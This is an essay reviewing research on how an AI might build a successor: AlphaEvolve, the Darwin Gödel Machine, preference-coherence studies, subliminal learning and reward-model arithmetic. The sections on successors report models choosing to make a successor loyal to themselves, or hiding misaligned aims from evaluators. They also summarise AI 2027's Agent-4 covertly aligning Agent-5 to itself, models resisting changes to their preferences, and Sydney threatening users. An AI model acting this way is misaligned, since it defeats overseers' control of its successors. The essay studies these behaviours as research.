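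Some AI-written programs do the whole job without a trained network. AlphaEvolve wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centers that has recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind says that engineers can read the rule, debug it and predict what it will do much more easily than they could with a trained network.

Many of the successes reported in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) came from improving trained networks. With AlphaEvolve's help, a network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid went from finding workable solutions 14% of the time to more than 88%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind was reporting on its own product and presumably chose the most impressive examples. The results suggest that a good code-writing AI makes trained networks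 more attractive, at least for now.

A score can be useful even if it is slow to compute. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) scored candidate programs by the upper bound they produced on ω, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Each program needed about 5 hours on a graphics chip to produce a bound. The researchers then rounded the solution to fractions, recalculated everything exactly and replaced each logarithm with a bound that erred on the safe side, so the final result doesn't depend on trusting the AI or the rounding in its program.

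Writing the scoring function can be hard even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An AI that wrote its successor's goal in code would face a similar problem, probably with a much vaguer goal and no mathematical proof to check the result against.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

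Some agents edit the program that runs them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, adapted the idea of the original Gödel machine, but their version tests each change on coding tasks instead of requiring a proof. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple scaffold with tools for running commands and editing files, and then repeats a loop:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
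2. Have that agent read the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, propose a new feature and add it to a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped produce better ones. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

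After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The best agent probably did worse there because choosing the highest score from a small set of tasks favours agents that got lucky on those tasks. A designer that picks its successor this way should expect it to do somewhat worse in use.

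The Darwin Gödel Machine made sensible engineering changes to its agents. The final agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. None of these changes altered the network's weights. The system also couldn't change its rules for choosing parent agents or maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the network to future work because of its cost and complexity, and they describe having the system rewrite its own training script as an exciting next step.

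The improved scaffold worked with other networks, but the gains varied a lot. The score rose from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. A successor made this way still gets its basic abilities, and any aims it has, from a trained network.

Written parts can pass on mistakes too. Pu and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the researchers Roesner and Kohno contaminated the coding tasks given to Hyperagents, a later system that can also edit its own improvement procedure. The tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had verified, and the system added an instruction to skip the certificate check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks. A person could find and delete that line, but removing a bad habit from a network's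 weights is much harder.

### Game-playing programs against trained networks

The AI-written planners for hidden-information puzzles and board games matched or outperformed language models that chose each move directly. A network trained for one game is usually harder to beat. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) includes some comparisons of this kind.

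Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. The model had no memory of earlier sessions apart from the code and notes it had saved. A separate program then scored the result on cases the model had never seen. They ran this process ten times for each of several sets of instructions. The table shows the set with the highest average score on each task, beside published results for learned networks.

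| Task | Agent-written programs, average | Agent-written programs, best run | Learned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle (points) | 132,455 | 159,603 | 99,916 to 625,377 |
| SZ-Tetris (rows cleared) | 223.0 | 278.8 | Averages of 218.0 to 263, best 320 |
| Matching product records (accuracy score, %) | 66.65 | 76.00 | 67.45 to 70.13 |

SZ-Tetris uses only the two awkward zigzag pieces. The average agent-written program cleared more rows than a well-known human-written policy, which cleared 183.6. It cleared about as many as some of the networks, but clearly fewer than the best ones.

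The gap in the game 2048 looks very large, but the two sides had different amounts of computing time. Agent-written programs had one second of processor time for a whole game, while one of the strongest networks had a second for every move. Each move adds a new tile worth 2.2 on average, so building a tile of 8,192 takes more than 3,700 moves. An agent-written program that reached that tile had less than a third of a millisecond per move. A fair comparison would give both sides the same time and also count the computing used to train the networks and run Claude.

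In a separate version of the 2048 task, Liang and colleagues supplied a fixed search engine and let the agent adjust only its settings. The engine uses expectimax, a small explicit maximizer. Much like the program for the tiger puzzle, it weighs each move by the chances of what could follow, here whether the new tile is a 2 (90% of the time) or a 4. This works because the rules give the exact probabilities and a few lines of code can simulate the whole game.

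Product matching is the only one of these three tasks where the input is messy human writing. The program has to decide whether two differently worded listings describe the same item. The best of ten runs produced a matcher that beat every listed network, but the average run did slightly worse than the networks. An earlier matcher built by people scored only 33.47%. The agent's matchers also learned from labelled examples, because the agent wrote a program that trained a model to recognize products instead of writing out the rules itself.

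### Value statements in the instruction file

Liang and colleagues ran these experiments mainly to find out whether a short statement of values would change what an agent builds. They wrote four statements based on a theory of human values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz:

- Openness favours bold rewrites and keeping several approaches alive.
- Conservation favours the smallest well-tested step, and stopping once the problem is solved.
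- Enhancement favours beating the record that others have set.
- Transcendence favours code that other people can follow and that helps everyone it affects.

One comparison group got a single sentence saying that the agent had no inherent values. Another got a placebo, about as long as the value statements, that described pleasures such as birdsong and late afternoon light. The agent's task and score were the same whatever the statement.

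The results differed most on a programming contest problem in which a program draws a fishing net to catch as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Agents with the openness statement averaged 571,927 points, those without values averaged 550,220, and those with the conservation statement averaged 511,544. The human winner of the original contest scored 566,997. All ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. Agents with the openness statement also had the highest average on five of the six tasks, all except 2048.

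The agents also wrote different kinds of programs. In the fishing problem, every conservation run kept a column-based search method, while every openness run used one of two more flexible methods. The openness runs produced longer and more complicated code on all six tasks, and in the two tasks where Liang and colleagues assessed maintainability, their code got lower average ratings.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Liang and colleagues made dozens of comparisons without adjusting for their number. By their usual test, even the placebo, a paragraph about birdsong, significantly lowered scores in the tile puzzle 2048, which is hard to explain. The advantage of openness over conservation is more convincing, since it appeared on most tasks and also held for a cheaper Claude model, though not for the cheapest one.

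These statements are very different from utility functions, because a trained network has to interpret them and they affect only how it works towards a score that someone else chose. But the results suggest that a maker's habits could influence whether it rebuilds its successor or patches the existing design. The effect was larger when the agent had more freedom. In the game 2048, the spread of average scores across statements was more than twice as large when the agent could rewrite the whole program as when it could only adjust the fixed engine. An AI building a general successor would have far more freedom than the agent had in either case.

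Liang and colleagues also let agents edit their own values during the fishing problem. The spread of scores shrank to about a third, with openness agents getting worse and conservation agents getting better. Most of the rewritten value statements became specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. The agents didn't protect their original values, although Omohundro's argument predicts that a system that cared about its values would. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because the agents may have treated the statements as working instructions instead of goals.

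### The amount of code

A general successor written by hand would need a huge amount of code, but that no longer looks like a sufficient reason to dismiss the idea. In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. The job covered 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day.

A port has a big advantage over a new program because the old program already defines the correct behaviour for every input. Tests can check whether the port matches it, and an agent can use a failed test to roughly locate the error. Writing half a million lines to an exact specification is therefore a very different task from deciding what a program of that size should do.

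An AI could try to port itself to a written program, running that program beside its own network and comparing their answers. But engineers porting an ordinary program can translate its source code piece by piece, and a network has no such code. Training a second network on the first one's answers doesn't require this translation.

### Where written programs win

Written programs have done best where a computer can test a candidate quickly and the test covers nearly everything people want from the program. The table shows how long a test takes in some of these projects. The time for the Darwin Gödel Machine is an estimate from its two-week run and includes the time each agent spent changing its code.

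| Project | What the search wrote | Score | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | A learning method | Accuracy on small prediction tasks | Less than a millisecond on one processor core |
| SZ-Tetris | A game-playing program | Rows cleared in 100 games | At most 100 seconds of processor time |
| AlphaEvolve on ω | An optimization program | A bound that exact arithmetic can check | About 5 hours on one graphics chip |
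| Darwin Gödel Machine | A scaffold | Share of coding tasks solved | About 8 hours |

For a general successor, the score is probably a bigger obstacle than testing time. Even if testing one candidate took a week, an AI with enough computers could test hundreds at once. But the score would leave things out, as the paperclip formulas did, and a longer search would only find more programs that exploit the gaps.

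AutoML-Zero had this problem even with a simple score. Real and colleagues warn that an evolved program can set an important constant to an expression whose value happens to be good on the training tasks but bad elsewhere. They had to find such lines by hand and replace them. A written program can thus rely on a coincidence in its training tasks, much as the CoinRun agent did.

A general successor would also be hard to write in code because it has to deal with situations its maker has never seen. If AutoML-Zero's results with many teachers are a guide, an AI that tried would probably end up writing a training program. The exceptions would be parts with exact rules and clear scores, such as a game engine, a scheduler or the code that multiplies matrices. AI systems already write some of these parts, and the trained network handles the other tasks.

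## 2021–2026: what a trained successor inherits

If a general successor is most likely to be a trained network, the classic argument about maximizers depends partly on what training carries over from the maker. A successor can inherit only the conflicting preferences its maker has, and recent large models show fewer of these in their stated choices than one might expect.

### Preference cycles in large models

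Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how coherent each of 23 language models' preferences were. They showed each model pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

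They then looked for cycles in randomly chosen groups of three events. A model answering at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and for the largest ones it was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to fit a utility function to each model's choices. They gave each event a utility that varies at random around an average μ, with a spread σ. The chance that the model picks event x over event y is then

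P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. If the gap is 1 and the number under the square root is also 1, the model picks x 84% of the time. If the number under the square root is 4, it picks x only 69% of the time. These fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that they had held back from the fit.

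Larger models also valued gambles more as an expected utility maximizer would. The utility they gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

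This is evidence against the view that AI systems will stay incoherent, but a lack of cycles is only one part of coherence, and the models did worse on some other measures. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Under this rule, a sum that arrives in n months is worth its amount divided by 1 + kn. If k is 0.1, $1,000 today is worth more than $1,500 in a year, which is worth $682. If both dates move back by five years, the $1,000 is worth $143 and the $1,500 is worth $183, so the preference reverses. An agent with this rule would plan to wait for the larger sum and change its mind when the time came. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic rule more closely, so this kind of inconsistency grew more regular with scale.

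Averaging over both orders of a question also makes a model that always picks the first option look exactly indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues think some models express indifference this way, which may be right, but a user sees only one order. An AI that labelled pairs for its successor in only one order would record its habit of picking the first option as a preference.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results. Its transitivity scores, on which 1 means no preference cycles, run from 0.957 for a small Qwen model from Alibaba to 1.000 for the OpenAI models it covers. However, the models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a third option could change how they weighed the first two, even without cycles in their preferences.

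### Errors that vary from run to run

Other evidence makes trained models look much less coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is variance's share of the total, added up over all the questions:

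error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Suppose a job will take 10 days, and two models estimate its length. Each has two answers that it gives equally often.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 11 and 17 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| Newer model | 9 and 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The newer model is more accurate and its answers vary less. But its error-incoherence is more than twice the older model's, because its bias has shrunk faster than its variance.

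Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software tasks and safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, even though their accuracy was about the same.

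Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty.

In an experiment that bears directly on successors, they wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking repeated steps downhill, and trained networks to imitate its steps. Then they let each network run on its own predictions. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that the networks learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

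In this case the maker was a hand-coded optimizer with one precise goal, and its trained imitators were less coherent than it was. So training can introduce inconsistency that the maker lacked. A maximizer that trained a network to take over its job might get a successor that shares its goal but pursues it erratically.

### Whether the two findings conflict

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different things. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues had models answer with one letter and averaged the answers over many runs. In the second, Hägele and colleagues often had models work through a long problem and measured the differences between runs, which averaging removes. A chess player who always prefers winning to drawing but makes different blunders in every game has a coherent utility function over results and very high error-incoherence.

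Erratic errors like these weaken the classic argument less than preference cycles do, but they matter more over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it completes a 100-step plan without error only 37% of the time. An agent that checks its work can do much better. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from E runs cut the variance by a factor of about E, though they noted that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its steps and try again.

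Values can also vary between runs. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. A forced choice between two options would probably have produced much more consistent answers.

Hägele and colleagues predict from their experiments that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this prediction relies on confusing a technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary one, and that such conclusions would be unjustified even if the results had gone the other way. The example of the two estimators supports the first objection, because nobody would ordinarily call the newer model the less coherent one. A commenter on RobertM's post added that AI companies are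 competing to build agents that stay coherent for longer and longer, which is hard to reconcile with models becoming less coherent as they improve.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results can't support a conclusion about the models, because an explanation unrelated to the models also fits. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic observation but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and different fixes.

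Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways a system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal, so training a network to do so should take considerable effort. But networks that can translate French are also a tiny fraction of possible networks, and training finds them. Hägele and colleagues claim only that becoming an optimizer shouldn't be easier than acquiring other properties.

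More importantly, they concede that their tasks had clear correct answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between the training objective and what the developers intended. They worry that if the objective were badly specified, which is the case the classic argument addresses, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

### Cycles that noise does not explain

Some trained models do have preference cycles that are more than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to pick the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people in the path of a runaway car to sacrifice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive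 rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues tested for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Choices based on any single ranking, with the same kind of noise on every item, meet this condition. Nearly every combination of model and task violated it by more than chance would allow, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

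This doesn't quite contradict *Utility Engineering*, where each event's utility has its own amount of noise. If the average utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and only A's is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10, the model picks B over C nearly every time but A over C only 58% of the time. That breaks the stricter condition without creating a cycle. But noise around a single utility function can't produce a clear cycle like GPT-OSS's.

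Chawla and colleagues think these cycles arise because one model contains several consistent rankings and each response draws on one of them. This is an old idea from voting theory. Suppose a model ranks three summaries X-Y-Z in a third of its responses, Y-Z-X in another third and Z-X-Y in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model picks X over Y two-thirds of the time, and it picks Y over Z and Z over X just as often.

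This explanation can be tested. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200. If each preference holds 80% of the time, they add up to 240, and the cycle must have some other source, such as a rule that compares summaries on two out of three criteria.

Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model needs. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and both factual tasks, but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small Chinese model, needed nearly five for the dilemmas and about four for isotope half-lives. Half-lives have one correct order, so the extra rankings there probably reflect guesswork more than conflicting values. The method becomes less reliable at around five rankings. The seven models were also small or medium-sized, while Mazeika and colleagues found the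 fewest cycles in the largest models.

They suggest that the rankings come from training text written by millions of people with incompatible values, and from feedback by many raters. If so, a successor trained on the same text could acquire the conflicts without inheriting any from its maker.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A maker can also pass on traits in ways that nobody would spot by reading the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

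1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student model, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on the numbers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal far more often after training. In a test by Nief and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B initially mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions of this kind. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

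Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. A toy network with two weights, u and v, both starting at 0, shows why the starting point could matter. Its output on number questions is u + v, and its liking for cats is v. After training, the teacher has u = 0 and v = 1, so its number output and its liking for cats are both 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 trains only to match the teacher's number output. Each step changes u and v equally, so both end at 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's liking for cats, although it trained only on numbers.

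Suppose a different student computes its number output from u and another weight, w. It matches the teacher's number just as well by setting u and w to 0.5, and its liking for cats stays at 0. Networks that start from different random weights store the same things in different weights, so there is no particular reason to expect that training one to match the other's numbers will also move its preferences toward the other's.

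Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the addition's size, or rank, was 32, but 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. The toy network suggests one possible reason. If 100 weights shared equally in the number output, v would move only to 0.01, and the student would pick up hardly any of the liking.

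The effect also depended on the prompt. The students were trained with a standard introductory prompt that told them they were Qwen. When the researchers removed that prompt before asking about animals, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the highest rate to 75.8%.

It is unclear whether the strongest results should be called artifacts. Cloud and colleagues got consistent effects with OpenAI's models through the company's own training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Nief and colleagues could study only open-weight models, and they focused on favourite animals.

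When an AI trains a successor, the starting weights matter most for what the successor inherits. If the AI trains a fresh copy of its own base model on its outputs, it could pass on preferences that no filter would catch by reading the text. If the successor starts from new random weights, it seems to learn only from what the data visibly contains. The experiments are evidence that traits can be passed on, but they transferred only a single preference, which a utility function can represent. None of them tested whether a preference cycle can be passed on.

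### What models choose for a successor

Models that help build their successors could also pass on their values deliberately. Omohundro's argument required, among other conditions, that a network care what its successors will pursue. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* bears on this condition. In it, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho trained versions of five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that "I" refers to its weights, and others learned that it refers to the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements.

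In one scenario, the model has built a much more capable successor on an operator's instructions and is about to retire. It chooses whether to train the successor as its own continuation, as an independent system that obeys the old model over the operator, or as one that follows the operator. In another scenario, the model can increase the share of the successor's training data that teaches one particular view of "I". The table gives the percentage of responses.

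| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator | Increased the share for its own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 4 | 0 | 96 | – |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 | 77 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 | 69 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 | 88 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 | 67 |

The unmodified models almost always deferred to the operator. A successor can share a model's family, goal or preferences, but not its exact weights or running process. Only the versions that identified with something a successor can share often chose continuation.

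The unmodified models' results were less reassuring in a third scenario, where no backup of the old model would remain. The models chose whether the successor would keep the old model's preferences and whether it would learn to identify with them. In 98% of responses, the unmodified models chose to have the successor keep their preferences. The difference from the first scenario suggests that the wording and the available options strongly affect what models choose, so neither percentage is a good estimate of what a model would do in general.

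Mazeika and colleagues found a related tendency when they asked models about futures in which one of the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of strongly held preferences. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its goals, although the models were only choosing between descriptions of futures.

What a model has read about AI can also affect its choices. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. In one, a model designing its successor's training can either make the successor adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to its own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude based the scenario on a passage from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to align Agent-5 to itself.

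Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, changing only the text about AI in the training data. The ordinary version picked the misaligned option in 45% of the scenarios drawn from articles, which cover many subjects besides successors. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about AIs that behaved badly raised it to 51%, and adding documents about AIs that behaved well lowered it to 9%. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

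An AI that wrote a small part of its successor's training data could probably have a similar influence, even if the successor started from new random weights. In this experiment, though, other language models wrote the documents on instruction. The trained model picked up behaviour that the documents described, whether or not the models that wrote them would have behaved that way.

### Stated choices and actions

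All of these results about successors come from multiple-choice questions. Hao and Ho's models had no tools and no access to weights, and the researchers say they measured stated preference, not attempted action. They also trained every version with a single random seed and did not test whether the effects would survive further training.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is a good reason to take this limitation seriously. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Three AI judges then compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

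Entries the models wrote for outcomes they preferred won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. If the models cared about outcomes as a person might, they should have worked harder on those entries. They could do better work, since entries written after a plea for extra effort won 76.8% of the time. They also did worse when the prize was harmful.

A model's stated values can also differ from those its choices imply. GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that such a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

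Stated preferences sometimes do predict behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Choosing a successor's training data might be more like giving advice than like writing a better essay, so stated preferences might predict it too. Still, the evidence that models would preserve their values is much weaker than the evidence that they say they would.

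### What a reward model does to a cycle

Training can also remove a maker's inconsistencies, depending on how the maker's choices reach the successor. Take the AI system that prefers summary X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and suppose that each preference holds 80% of the time. The maker can turn these choices into rewards by fitting a reward model, a network that gives each summary a single score s. In the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores predict the choices through the formula

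P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

When two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and when one scores about 1.39 higher, its predicted chance is 80%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the actual choices as closely as possible.

Consider the score of X. The comparison with Y pushes it up, because X usually beats Y. The comparison with Z pushes it down, because Z usually beats X. Each push is proportional to the difference between 80% and the rate that the current scores predict. At the best fit the two pushes balance, which requires

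s(X) − s(Y) = s(Z) − s(X)

The same reasoning for Y gives s(Y) − s(Z) = s(X) − s(Y), so all three gaps around the cycle are equal. The gaps must also add up to zero, since going from X to Y to Z and back to X returns to the same score. Each gap is therefore zero, and the reward model scores all three equally despite the strong cycle in the preferences.

A network that imitates the maker's choices can keep the cycle at its full strength of 80%. Its average loss is 0.50 per comparison, while the reward model's is 0.69, the same as guessing. In this case, imitation reproduces the maker more faithfully, including the maker's incoherence.

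In practice, cycles are rarely so even. Suppose the maker prefers Z to X only 60% of the time, while the other two preferences stay at 80%. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.27 for X, 0 for Y and −0.27 for Z.

| Comparison | Maker picks the first | Reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 80% | 57% |
| Y against Z | 80% | 57% |
| X against Z | 40% | 63% |

The reward model has dropped the weakest preference and kept the other two in a milder form. Training a successor on these scores can then exaggerate the differences between them. Reward training favours whatever scores highest, even by a small margin, so a successor trained for long enough would pick X over Z nearly every time, although its maker usually picked Z.

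### What the scores leave in place

A successor can still prefer some options to others when the reward model scores them equally. The rule that trained Zoph and Le's controller makes each update proportional to the reward minus the average of recent rewards. If X, Y and Z all earn the same reward, that difference is zero and training on them changes nothing. A successor that starts as a copy of its maker would therefore keep the whole cycle, even though the reward model doesn't represent it. One that starts from other weights would keep its existing tendencies in choosing among the three.

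The reward model removes the cycle only if it scores the summaries themselves. Developers could instead have it score answers to the question "Which is better, X or Y?" The answer "X" could then score 1.39 higher than "Y", and in the other two questions "Y" could beat "Z" and "Z" could beat "X" by the same amount. The three gaps don't have to add up to zero, because each question has its own pair of scores. A successor trained on these rewards would learn the cycle and, with enough training, would give the cyclic answers almost every time.

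Methods that remove noise can likewise make a cycle worse. A maker might label each pair nine times and train its successor on the majority answer. For a preference that holds 70% of the time, the majority answer would match it about 90% of the time, so the successor would be less erratic than its maker. But the same procedure would make each preference in the 80% cycle hold about 98% of the time.

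Later training also doesn't fully erase what came before. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still picked the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The version trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the effects of early training weren't always predictable.

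Developers commonly train models on scores for individual answers, which may already remove some cycles. That could be one reason Mazeika and colleagues found so few in the largest models, but those models also differ from smaller ones in size and training data. A direct test would start with a maker that has a known cycle and use it to train several successors, some by imitation and some on scores, from both shared and fresh weights. Counting the cycles in each group would separate what the successors got from their maker from what the training method added or removed.

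## Whether a more capable AI would stop training networks

An AI that trains its successor can't be sure which of its own traits the successor will keep. Human developers face a similar uncertainty, and for now they also decide what their AI systems build. A much more capable AI that decided for itself what to build might not want to risk a successor that doesn't share its goals, if it has any. It could keep training networks anyway, switch to a design it understands better, or build nothing.

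### The case for a design the builder understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, are probably the best-known critics of training as a way to make very capable AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI systems are "grown rather than crafted", a bit like an organism. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an essay on the book's website, they call the current approach a dead end for making AI safe but grant that it works well for making AI capable. One of their examples is Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users, and researchers still don't know exactly why.

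Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build a safe superintelligence if they understood what they were doing and had "a different array of formal tools". They consider the hand-coded AI of the 1950s to the 1990s misguided and don't want to go back to it.

Their argument is about human builders, but an AI that cares about its goals would have a similar reason to distrust training. If people have little control over the goals a network ends up with, an AI using the same training methods may have little control too.

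This is a reason to prefer a design that the builder understands, and an explicit maximizer is only one such design. Another is a program made of many small rules, each of which the builder has checked. So someone can agree with everything Yudkowsky and Soares believe about training and still doubt that an AI would write a utility function for its successor.

### Agent-4's successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which an AI changes the way it builds AI. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain wants the next system, Agent-5, to follow the company's written rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself instead.

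Agent-4 has the incoherence problem. Its training has left it with conflicting habits, and it can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can keep growing and work out its own goals later.

An incoherent AI may have no single goal to write down, but it can still give its successor a goal that refers to the AI that built it, much as a person who doesn't know what they want from life can still hire a bodyguard. That goal is still hard to define. Agent-5 could keep Agent-4 very safe by storing every copy of it on a disk and never running them, or it could persuade Agent-4 to want something that is easier to protect. Ruling out such solutions requires a definition of Agent-4's interests, which Agent-4 avoided writing.

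Agent-5 isn't fully hand-coded either. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "arguably a completely new paradigm", but add that it will still involve neural networks.

The story is a guess, and its writers treat it as one. They compare predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They have also said that 2027 was their single most likely year for such AI and their median estimates were somewhat later. The story is useful mainly because it describes a switch in enough detail for people to find the difficult steps.

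### Whether a network could build a maximizer without becoming one

Contributors to AI safety forums have argued about the switch in more general terms. One contributor, who doubts that capable AI will be strongly coherent, asked others whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximizer of one simple utility function. He said he would refuse. People and animals have many values that matter more in some situations than in others, and evolution hasn't turned any of them into maximizers. He expects the same of advanced AI.

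Another contributor replied that an agent can leave its own values alone and still build a separate system that is a maximizer. People aren't maximizers, and they are working hard on AI. The reply went on to say that a strongly coherent system must be possible because a builder can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans. With a language model, the loop might work like this:

1. The model proposes 50 plans.
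2. For each plan, it lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
3. Ordinary code works out each plan's expected utility from a written utility function.
4. The code carries out the plan that scores highest.

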